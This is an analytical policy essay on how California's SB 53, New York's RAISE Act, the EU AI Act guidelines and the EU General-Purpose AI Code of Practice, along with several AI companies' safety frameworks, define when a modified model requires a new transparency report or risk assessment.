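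Google's framework comes closest to what the clause requires. Frontier Risk noted that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, appears to have no separate document for legal compliance, so the Frontier Safety Framework presumably serves for California as well. Its criterion is the test Google DeepMind uses to decide when to repeat a full assessment: the new version must be materially more capable, and Google must believe the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks.

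The test would work less well for deciding when to publish a report. Because both parts must be true, a version that Google had retrained to refuse less, with no gain in capability, would not be substantially modified. Neither would a version that was much better at programming, as long as Google still thought the risks acceptable. In the second case, the public would get neither a new assessment nor a new report because of Google's own view of the risk, which the report is meant to let people examine.

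OpenAI says its framework is its frontier AI framework under California law, and its Model Reports are the law's transparency reports. But its rule on updating a report when risks change applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Its examples of reasons to update a report are further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

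Those examples would be a reasonable starting point for a Californian criterion, and OpenAI presumably offers most of its models in both places. They also cover integrations, which Google's test leaves out. But the timing doesn't fit, because OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after completing a risk assessment, while California requires a developer to publish the report on a substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model.

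xAI (2025) declared in its December 2025 framework that it complied with California's law, and it quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI could have used such scores to decide when a model had changed enough to need a new report, but it did not connect them to modified versions.

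In its next version, xAI (2026) promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also said it "may" run smaller evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. Like OpenAI's similar language on its own lighter tests, this describes when the company might test a model but not when it will publish a report.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic therefore might not use that policy's "significantly more capable" test for California. The announcement covers capability tiers, safeguards, security for model weights and incident response, but not how Anthropic decides whether a model is substantially modified. In the same post,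 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but did not define the phrase.

METR also lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies with published frameworks. When Meta released Muse Spark in April, it said it had evaluated the model extensively under an updated framework (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark was a new model, so this doesn't show how Meta would treat a modified one.

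Companies that state no criterion could argue that a developer that publishes a full system card with every version doesn't need to distinguish updates that require a report from those that don't. If this is their practice, they could satisfy the clause by saying so in one sentence. Without that sentence, xAI's framework, and probably OpenAI's, seem to omit something the law requires them to describe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says more broadly that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but on this clause the text of the frameworks supports its complaint.

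### How California dropped its numerical test

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have used compute and cost thresholds to determine which modified models to regulate. The version the Legislature passed in August 2024 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

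A fine-tuned model below those figures was a "covered model derivative". The term also included unmodified copies, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The bill therefore settled whether connecting a model to new tools matters, which SB 53 leaves open, though it did so for a different purpose.

The fine-tuning threshold was meant mainly to determine who was responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model above the threshold became the developer of the resulting model and took on a developer's duties. Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the risks of derivatives. The threshold was not meant to determine whether a developer that updated its own model owed the public a new report.

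If the test had been used as a disclosure trigger, a developer could have applied it from its training logs and an auditor could have checked the answer. But it would have missed any update that used little compute. To count, fine-tuning would have had to use another 30 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 6 percent for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

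According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, committee amendments would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027 and required outside audits starting in 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

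A California Assembly analysis described the July 2025 version of SB 53 as "light-touch." The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report for each released model, but the analysis noted that it set no particular standards for the protocols. At that stage, every company that owed a report also had to have a protocol.

Later amendments separated the two duties. According to the California Assembly's list of changes, the protocols became "frontier AI frameworks", which only large frontier developers must have, while developers with lower revenue only have to produce a less demanding transparency report. This is probably why smaller developers must recognise a substantially modified model but don't have to explain how they do so. The drafters may not have intended this, since the explanation was part of the framework that smaller companies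 no longer needed.

The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. This left California with no official who could update the law's definitions without going back to the Legislature. It did not directly cause the gap, because the power did not extend to deciding what counts as a modification.

Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a definition applies. "Substantially modified" would benefit most from that check, but it isn't among the terms the department reviews. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt some regulations, but they concern which federal incident-reporting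 rules can stand in for California's. A definition of "substantially modified" would therefore probably have to come from the Legislature or a court.

### Where New York still differs

New York's legislature first passed a different law in June 2025. Under that text, a frontier model had to cross the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It did not require a transparency report, but a large developer had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and review it every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities.

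According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the amended act of March 2026 (chapter 96 of that year's laws) closely follows California's. New York took its language on transparency reports from California (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), including the undefined phrase "substantially modified." The rewrite added a duty to report on individual modified models but dropped the rule on distilled models, which would have covered one common way of making them.

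The main remaining difference is that New York has a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could define "substantially modified" without a new statute, which no California agency appears able to do. Its definition could also matter in California, because a developer that releases the same model in both states is likely to publish one report for both.

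According to the memo Hochul issued when she signed the first version, New York's negotiators also agreed that a developer reporting a safety incident could explain the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo. The agreement concerns incident reports and sets no test for how much modification matters. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with modest compute still owes no transparency report in either state.

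## Does the EU AI Act have a modification test for general-purpose models?

Unlike the state laws, the EU AI Act defines its term for a significant change, "substantial modification", but the definition covers only AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, keep assessing the risks. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company or other body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In July 2025 the European Commission added a numerical test for changed models, but it applies only when someone other than the original provider makes the change.

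### The test for AI systems

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system already on the market or in use must meet two conditions to be a substantial modification. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, training data and human oversight. Second, the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

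A substantially modified AI system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, as Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe. But under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change did not affect.

One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the last twelve months of applications or lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Lowering the required score involves no training, but it could still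 change the system's risks.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by covering more future changes in the initial one.

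A planned change can still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The alarm system now receives scores based on a different patient population, and may perform worse although it has not changed.

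Unlike the state laws, Article 3(23) specifies a baseline. A provider has to compare a changed system with the one in its initial conformity assessment, which should stop a series of small updates from going unnoticed. In practice, a provider may still judge each update separately. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether several minor updates add up to a substantial modification. He also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, which would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, three of the companies that supported the series of papers.

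The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For many systems already in service on those dates, the duties will apply only if their designs change significantly afterwards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as reasons for these dates.

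The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* also requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes them among its planned guidelines, and Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that they were still in preparation. He recommends that they cover fine-tuning, new tools, revised system prompts and changes to safeguards, and that they list changes that do and don't qualify as substantial.

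The definition of substantial modification fits general-purpose chatbots badly, even though they are AI systems. A chatbot that its provider does not offer for a high-risk use has no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare an update with. A company that turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. But if the developer makes the chatbot much better at hacking, the high-risk rules do not obviously apply.

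### Documentation and continuous risk assessment

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and include at least the information listed in Annex XI. The AI Office and national authorities can request it. Providers must also maintain separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems.

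Article 53's duty to keep technical documentation up to date has no materiality threshold. California requires a new report only for a substantially modified model, whereas under Article 53 even a modest update can make the documentation out of date. But officials receive the documentation only on request, so a provider could neglect it for a long time before anyone noticed. It is also unclear whether the provider must run new tests, because the duty is to document the model's evaluations, and a provider could argue that it had accurately recorded the old ones.

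Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if their models pose no systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the risk assessment as continuous. According to paragraph 24, the assessment may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before "key decisions" in the model's lifecycle.

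The Commission doesn't define "key decision". Releasing a much more capable version seems to be one, but a developer could reasonably argue that a minor update, a new tool or a looser filter is not. Developers that signed the EU Code of Practice have more specific commitments on when to update their reports.

### One model, however many updates

In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The same applies to development that another company does on the provider's behalf.

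If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and then 2 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning over the following year, the Commission would still regard the result as the same model, even under a new name or version number. It would do so although the later training uses four times as much compute as pre-training and might transform the model's abilities. Only another large pre-training run would begin a new model.

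The Commission's reason is that developers distil models, merge their weights and store them at lower precision, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a developer distils a small model from its own larger one, the small model would apparently belong to the larger model's lifecycle, unless the small model had a large pre-training run of its own. The EU rules therefore at least partly address distillation, which neither state law mentions.

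A good argument for this approach is that if each major update created a new model, developers would have a reason to split their work into updates just below the threshold. With a single lifecycle, the duty to assess risk continues however the developer divides or labels its work, and compute from each round of training counts toward the same total.

The drawback is that no particular event makes a new assessment due. Without a deadline, a developer can always claim that it is still assessing the risk. Outsiders also can't infer from an update that the developer should have produced a new document.

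The approach also creates an odd result for companies that build products on these models. In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of the recruitment system replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version. This could be a substantial modification of the recruitment system, depending on what the vendor planned for in its conformity assessment. But if the model's developer produced the newer version by further training, the developer has not created a new model.

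Treating an updated version as the same model could also make it harder for the developer to claim the Act's exemption for early testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Developers often show updated versions to selected customers first, but a version that is legally the same model is already on the market. Schnurr asks for guidance on such previews but does not make this argument.

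The guidelines say little about the period before release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with the consultation draft, the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but the final text offers no significant explanation.

The European Commission describes its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission will base it on the guidelines. The Commission can revise them when necessary, but in May 2026 the official page still showed the original publication date and no revision. Mondaq dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date on the official page.

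### When another company changes the model

The Commission treats a downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes another provider's model on its own account, quite differently. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the change leads to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses training compute. In paragraph 63 it sets the threshold at more than a third of the compute that the original provider used to train the model. (Elsewhere in the guidelines, it mistakenly refers to this as the criterion in paragraph 60.)

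If modifiers can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission tells them to use a third of the relevant threshold instead. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, and the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its training compute? | Modifier becomes a provider above |
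|---|---|---|
| Trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Trained with 10^26 FLOP | Yes | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Any model with systemic risk | No, and it can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | No, and it can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback for models with systemic risk assumes the original model was trained with only 10^25 FLOP, so it can be far too low for the largest models. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP, or 2 percent of the original compute. If the company knows the original figure or can reasonably estimate it, it is well below the threshold. Otherwise the fallback applies, and the company has used three times the fallback amount and probably becomes a provider. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create legal duties for customers who can't reasonably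 estimate it.

A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting what it changed and summarising the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

The same company can get the opposite result under the state laws. If it fine-tuned the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would exceed California's 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier developer but not the EU's threshold for a provider of the modified model.

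### Is a third the right threshold?

The Commission says it uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Training on the same extra data therefore takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, so a fixed threshold would more often affect companies that modify large models. California's abandoned SB 1047 had a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU figure is close to this for a 10^26 FLOP model but more than five times higher for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model.

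By the same reasoning, the EU test is hard to meet. If compute is proportional to both parameters and examples, fine-tuning a model of fixed size reaches a third of the original compute only if it uses about a third as many examples as the original training. Fine-tuning usually uses far less data. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

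The compute threshold is a poor way to detect many dangerous changes. Removing a model's refusals could take only 10^22 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the threshold for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Merging the weights of two models may use almost no training compute.

The Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the compute figure is only indicative. It also says that each case needs its own assessment. But a company that wants to know its duties will probably look at the compute figure. The Commission explicitly allows exceptions in both directions when deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, but not in its explanation of the one-third criterion.

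A better defence of the high threshold is that the original provider remains responsible for the original model. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee smaller modifications, including attempts to remove refusals, in its own risk assessment. The argument is fairly convincing for well-known techniques such as fine-tuning away refusals, but weaker when a modifier uses private data on a dangerous subject, because the original provider may not know the data exists.

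The Commission says in a footnote that control over a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. If a business fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service without receiving the weights, the original provider could therefore be responsible for a modification its customer designed.

The Commission expects a model's systemic risk to change significantly once someone has modified it with more than a third of the original compute. That should be just as true when the original provider does the training, which makes the lack of a similar test for that provider harder to defend. The original provider can foresee the change better and already has duties for the model, so it doesn't need a threshold to determine whether those duties apply. But the Commission could have used the same figure as a minimum, requiring a full assessment whenever the provider's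 own later training passed a third of the original compute. This would miss small, risky updates, but it would set at least one clear point at which a new assessment was due.

### Updates that can change an original provider's duties

An update can still move a model into the systemic-risk category. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. As under the state laws, a round of reinforcement learning can take the total past the threshold. The provider would then have to meet the Article 55 duties without having created a new model.

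A provider can argue in its notification that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission accepts the argument, the Article 55 duties stop applying. Under paragraph 42, the provider must notify the Commission again if there is, or will be, "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind that decision, or if it learns that the information it originally gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse the exemption.

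This rule is the closest the guidelines come to a modification test for an original provider's own updates. It can cover more than training, because the Commission advises providers to support their argument for an exemption with facts such as expected tool use, the amount of text a model can handle at once and benchmark results. If the Commission relied on a model having no access to tools, adding them could require a new notification even if the weights were unchanged. The provider first decides whether the change is substantial, but the Commission can compare the new facts with those it has on file. The rule doesn't help with the most advanced models, because their providers are unlikely to win an exemption.

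Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model, including open-source models. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), the Commission's guidelines left the rules on updating this summary to a template, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025. The regulator, rather than the developer, therefore sets the criterion for an update. But the summary covers training data, not risk, so a new system prompt, a new tool or a looser filter would give the provider nothing to add.

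## When does the EU Code of Practice require new documents or a new risk assessment?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. A new version of a model can require new documents under the Transparency chapter without any new test. The Safety and Security chapter can require the developer to finish a risk assessment before releasing the version.

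### New versions and the model's documentation

Signatories document a model when they put it on the market. Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires them to update the documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including changes in updated versions of the same model. The measure gives no test for which changes are relevant. Signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model reached the market.

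Signatories can use a standard form to document their models. One entry, as reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, lists the publicly available versions that the documentation covers. A version with a new name should therefore require an update, while a change released under the old name is easier to leave out. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* also marks who receives each item. Signatories must offer some items to companies that build on the model, but the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after the AI Office requests them. A signatory could update every entry affected by the new version without testing the model again.

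### Which versions count as the model

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as independent experts appointed by the Commission. The chapter treats one model as having many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. It generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use.

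Under this broad meaning of "model", a model that gains a web browser is a different version even if its weights are the same, so new tools can set off the chapter's duties. California and New York left open whether new tools make a model a different version. The chapter's one exception is that "model" means a single version when a signatory compares two models to decide whether one is as safe as the other.

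### Lighter tests at points the developer chooses

Signatories must assess a model's risks continuously, as the Commission also expects under its guidelines. Measure 1.2 divides this assessment into quick tests and a full process. Signatories run the quick tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses per answer, or what tools it has. Measure 1.1 of this chapter requires them to describe and justify the trigger points in their safety framework.

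The quick tests don't have to meet the chapter's standards for a full evaluation, such as using independent external evaluators. The signatory uses the results, along with what it learns from monitoring the released model and from serious incidents, to decide whether to test more widely or deeply, or to run the full process.

In the full process, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The signatory can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For example, if a model gains a web browser, the signatory might run new hacking tests but reuse its old biology results. Reusing those results would be a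 mistake if the browser also helped the model find technical information it couldn't recall. The signatory decides whether to check for this.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to comply with the Code. Its trigger points include every doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and the moments before a developer gives the model new tools or opens it to new teams. METR left a blank for the developer to justify these choices and warned that the template does not represent METR's recommendations. OpenAI adopted the same compute trigger in 2023 and later dropped it.

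The companies' own frameworks are less definite than the Code. OpenAI and xAI say only that they "may" run lighter tests when they update a model, and Google treats its quick tests as optional. The Code lets signatories choose their trigger points but commits them to testing at those points, so this wording looks weaker than that commitment. Anthropic did not mention any trigger points when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework.

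### When the case for accepting a risk no longer holds

Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification for regarding the model's risks as acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires it to update the report, and run the full process again, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

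| Example | What it could cover |
|---|---|
| A condition that the signatory listed in advance has occurred | A new version passes a test that the signatory had relied on the model failing |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (such as its access to tools and computation) have changed or will change materially | Further post-training, more tools, more computation per answer |
| The model's uses, or the products that include it, have changed or will change materially | A chatbot model that now operates industrial equipment |
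| A serious incident or near miss has occurred | An attack carried out with the model, or with a similar one |
| Evidence about the tests has changed | Researchers find a much better way to draw out a model's hacking skills |

The list explicitly includes changes that need no training, such as new tools and longer reasoning. A developer may also have to do a new assessment without having changed anything. If another company's similar model helps someone carry out a serious attack, or a better testing method appears, the old justification may be out of date.

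The Code gives a material change in capabilities as an example of a ground for updating the report. Read literally, that makes the second half of Google's two-part test unnecessary, since a signatory would not also have to believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. METR's template follows the literal reading, because it commits the developer to the full process whenever a model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially. A company could reply that the examples only illustrate the general rule, and that a gain in capability doesn't undermine a justification if the safeguards are still strong enough.

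The literal reading fits the wording better, but it depends on the word "materially", which the chapter's glossary does not define. In the recitals, signatories accept that they should interpret the measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a change is probably material if it matters for those risks. Better programming ability could count because it may also help with hacking, while better poetry would not.

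"Reasonable grounds to believe" also gives the AI Office a stronger basis for challenging a developer than the companies' own wording does. Anthropic's trigger depends on its own judgment, and Google's on its own belief. Lawyers usually treat "reasonable grounds" as an objective standard, so the AI Office could argue that a developer should have recognised the problem from its own test results, even if it sincerely did not.

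### Conditions the developer lists in advance

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the developer's justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. Suppose a developer accepts a model's biology risk because the model fails most questions about laboratory work and a filter blocks dangerous requests. The developer can foresee that this justification would fail if, for example, a later version answered the questions correctly or users found a way around the filter. Once the report lists these conditions, the developer has a reason to update it if either one occurs.

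This is the most useful of the Code's triggers, because the developer has to state it before knowing which updates it will want to release. The AI Office can then check later versions against the list. But the developer also chooses how precise to be. A score on a named test would show whether the condition had been met, whereas "a significant increase in biological knowledge" would leave the original question unanswered.

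The signatory must also build a safety margin into its decision that the risks are acceptable. The margin has to account for possible errors in the assessment, safeguards that people might get round, and improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. A developer that leaves a wide margin can therefore release several small improvements without undermining its justification, which was also the idea behind Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. The Code sets no size for the margin, but it requires the developer to measure each improvement against a fixed baseline, the justification in its last report. Ten small updates that together use up the margin should trigger a new assessment, if the developer tracks their combined effect.

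The justification also depends on the signatory's own risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which it would need stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory can revise its framework, including the tiers, at any time, but it must explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far in arguing that defining the tiers in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release.

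### Changes that have to wait

If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the report and the full assessment before making the change available on the market. This is the clearest requirement to assess before release among the California, New York and EU rules for a developer's own updated model.

It also gives a developer a strong reason to decide that a change is immaterial. Under the chapter's guidance, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that considers its update material may have to wait that long before releasing it, although it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. If it considers the change immaterial, it can release the update immediately.

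A signatory that must update for another reason, such as an incident or a new discovery about the model, has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so after becoming aware of it. The same deadline seems to apply to a modified model that only the signatory's own staff use, but Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to use such a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

### The six-month update

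Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among their most capable on the market. The update must be based on a new run of the full process. This should catch gradual changes that nobody considered material, but only in the top models, so a small, cheap model that improves quickly has no scheduled report update.

A signatory can skip the update in three cases: if the model's capabilities, tendencies and/or affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk identified.

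The Code's exception for unchanged models omits the word "materially", so on its face even a small gain in capability keeps the six-month duty in place. That is sensible for a rule meant to catch small changes. OpenAI's version adds the word, which turns a nearly automatic check into a judgement. The Code's "and/or" causes a smaller problem, because a signatory could argue that unchanged capabilities are enough for the exception even if it has added tools, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

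The exception for a forthcoming model depends on when the signatory expects to release it. If the signatory postpones the release, the exception no longer applies and the signatory presumably must provide the update, but the Code sets no new deadline.

### What the AI Office receives and when

For a new model, the signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. For an update to the report, Measure 7.7 allows five business days after the update is "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a developer that has finished its assessment can release a new version before any official has read about it.

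A signatory may also postpone a report by up to 15 business days to make a release easier, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. If the 15 days are added to the usual five business days, the full update could arrive four weeks after customers got the new version.

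The reports are much more detailed than those California requires. They must cover all relevant test results, the system prompt and the differences between versions, and companies may redact only what national security laws require. They must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. An official could use that outline to ask why a planned round of post-training had not led to a new report.

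The public sees less because Signatories publish a summary of the framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI also uses its Model Reports as its California transparency reports, so state law may make some of this material public.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The third exception to the six-month update comes from a test in Appendix 2 of the chapter. A signatory compares a version with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, and must meet three conditions:

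- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the version to cause the harm in question.
- The version's scores on light, state-of-the-art benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

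If a version passes, independent external evaluators don't have to test it for that risk before release, and the signatory doesn't have to give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. The signatory also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the version passes for every systemic risk identified, the signatory can skip the six-month update. The signatory must still run the full process before putting a model on the market, justify the comparison in the Model Report, and update the report if something undermines its justification.

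This is a reasonable way to save effort on a weaker model or a minor update, because outside evaluators are scarce. But it would work badly without the condition about known differences. A version retrained to refuse fewer requests might have the same benchmark scores as before, even though the developer would know that its safeguards were weaker.

The weakness is that a version that passed the comparison can meet all the conditions for a reference model and become the reference for the next version. The conditions are that the model has completed the full process with an acceptable result, the AI Office has received its report, and the signatory has enough information about the model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

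Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a hacking benchmark, each update adds two points, and the developer treats gains of up to three points as minor. The second update scores 44 percent, which exceeds the three-point limit when compared with the original model but not when compared with the first update. If the developer always compares each update with the previous one, the tenth update scores 60 percent and no external evaluator has had to test any of the ten.

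| Version | Score | Gain over the original | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – |
| First | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 44% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Tenth | 60% | 20 points | 2 points |

The Code has some protection against this. The signatory must use a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, and the AI Office can read each comparison. A developer that looked at the whole series would also have reasonable grounds to think the risk had grown, but the chapter doesn't require anyone to look at it. Requiring signatories to compare each new version with the last one that external evaluators tested would fix most of the problem.

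The chain can start with a model that never went through the Code's process, because any model on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can be a reference if it meets the other conditions. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models then on the EU market. The most capable models of late 2026 would fail a direct comparison with these, but smaller models might pass.

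If a model stops qualifying as a reference model, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped. The signatory can apparently keep the dependent model on the market in the meantime, unless it concludes that the dependent model's risks are unacceptable too.

### Who writes each criterion

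| Criterion | Who writes it | What the AI Office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests | The signatory | The points and their justification, in the unredacted framework |
| Risk tiers and safety margins | The signatory | Both, in the framework and Model Report |
| Conditions that would defeat the justification | The signatory | The list, in the Model Report |
| "Materially undermined" and its five examples | Fixed in the Code | An updated report, if the signatory decides that one is due |
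| Six-month update and its exceptions | Fixed in the Code | An updated report, but no notice of a skipped one |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | Fixed in the Code | The signatory's justification, in the Model Report |
| Filing deadlines | Fixed in the Code | The reports, and any request for more time |

The signatory writes three of these seven criteria and applies all of them except the one for extra filing time, which depends on the AI Office's view of the signatory's good faith. Even the four criteria fixed in the Code depend partly on the signatory's choices. For example, whether an update has undermined a justification depends on what the justification was, and one based on high risk tiers and vague conditions is hard to undermine.

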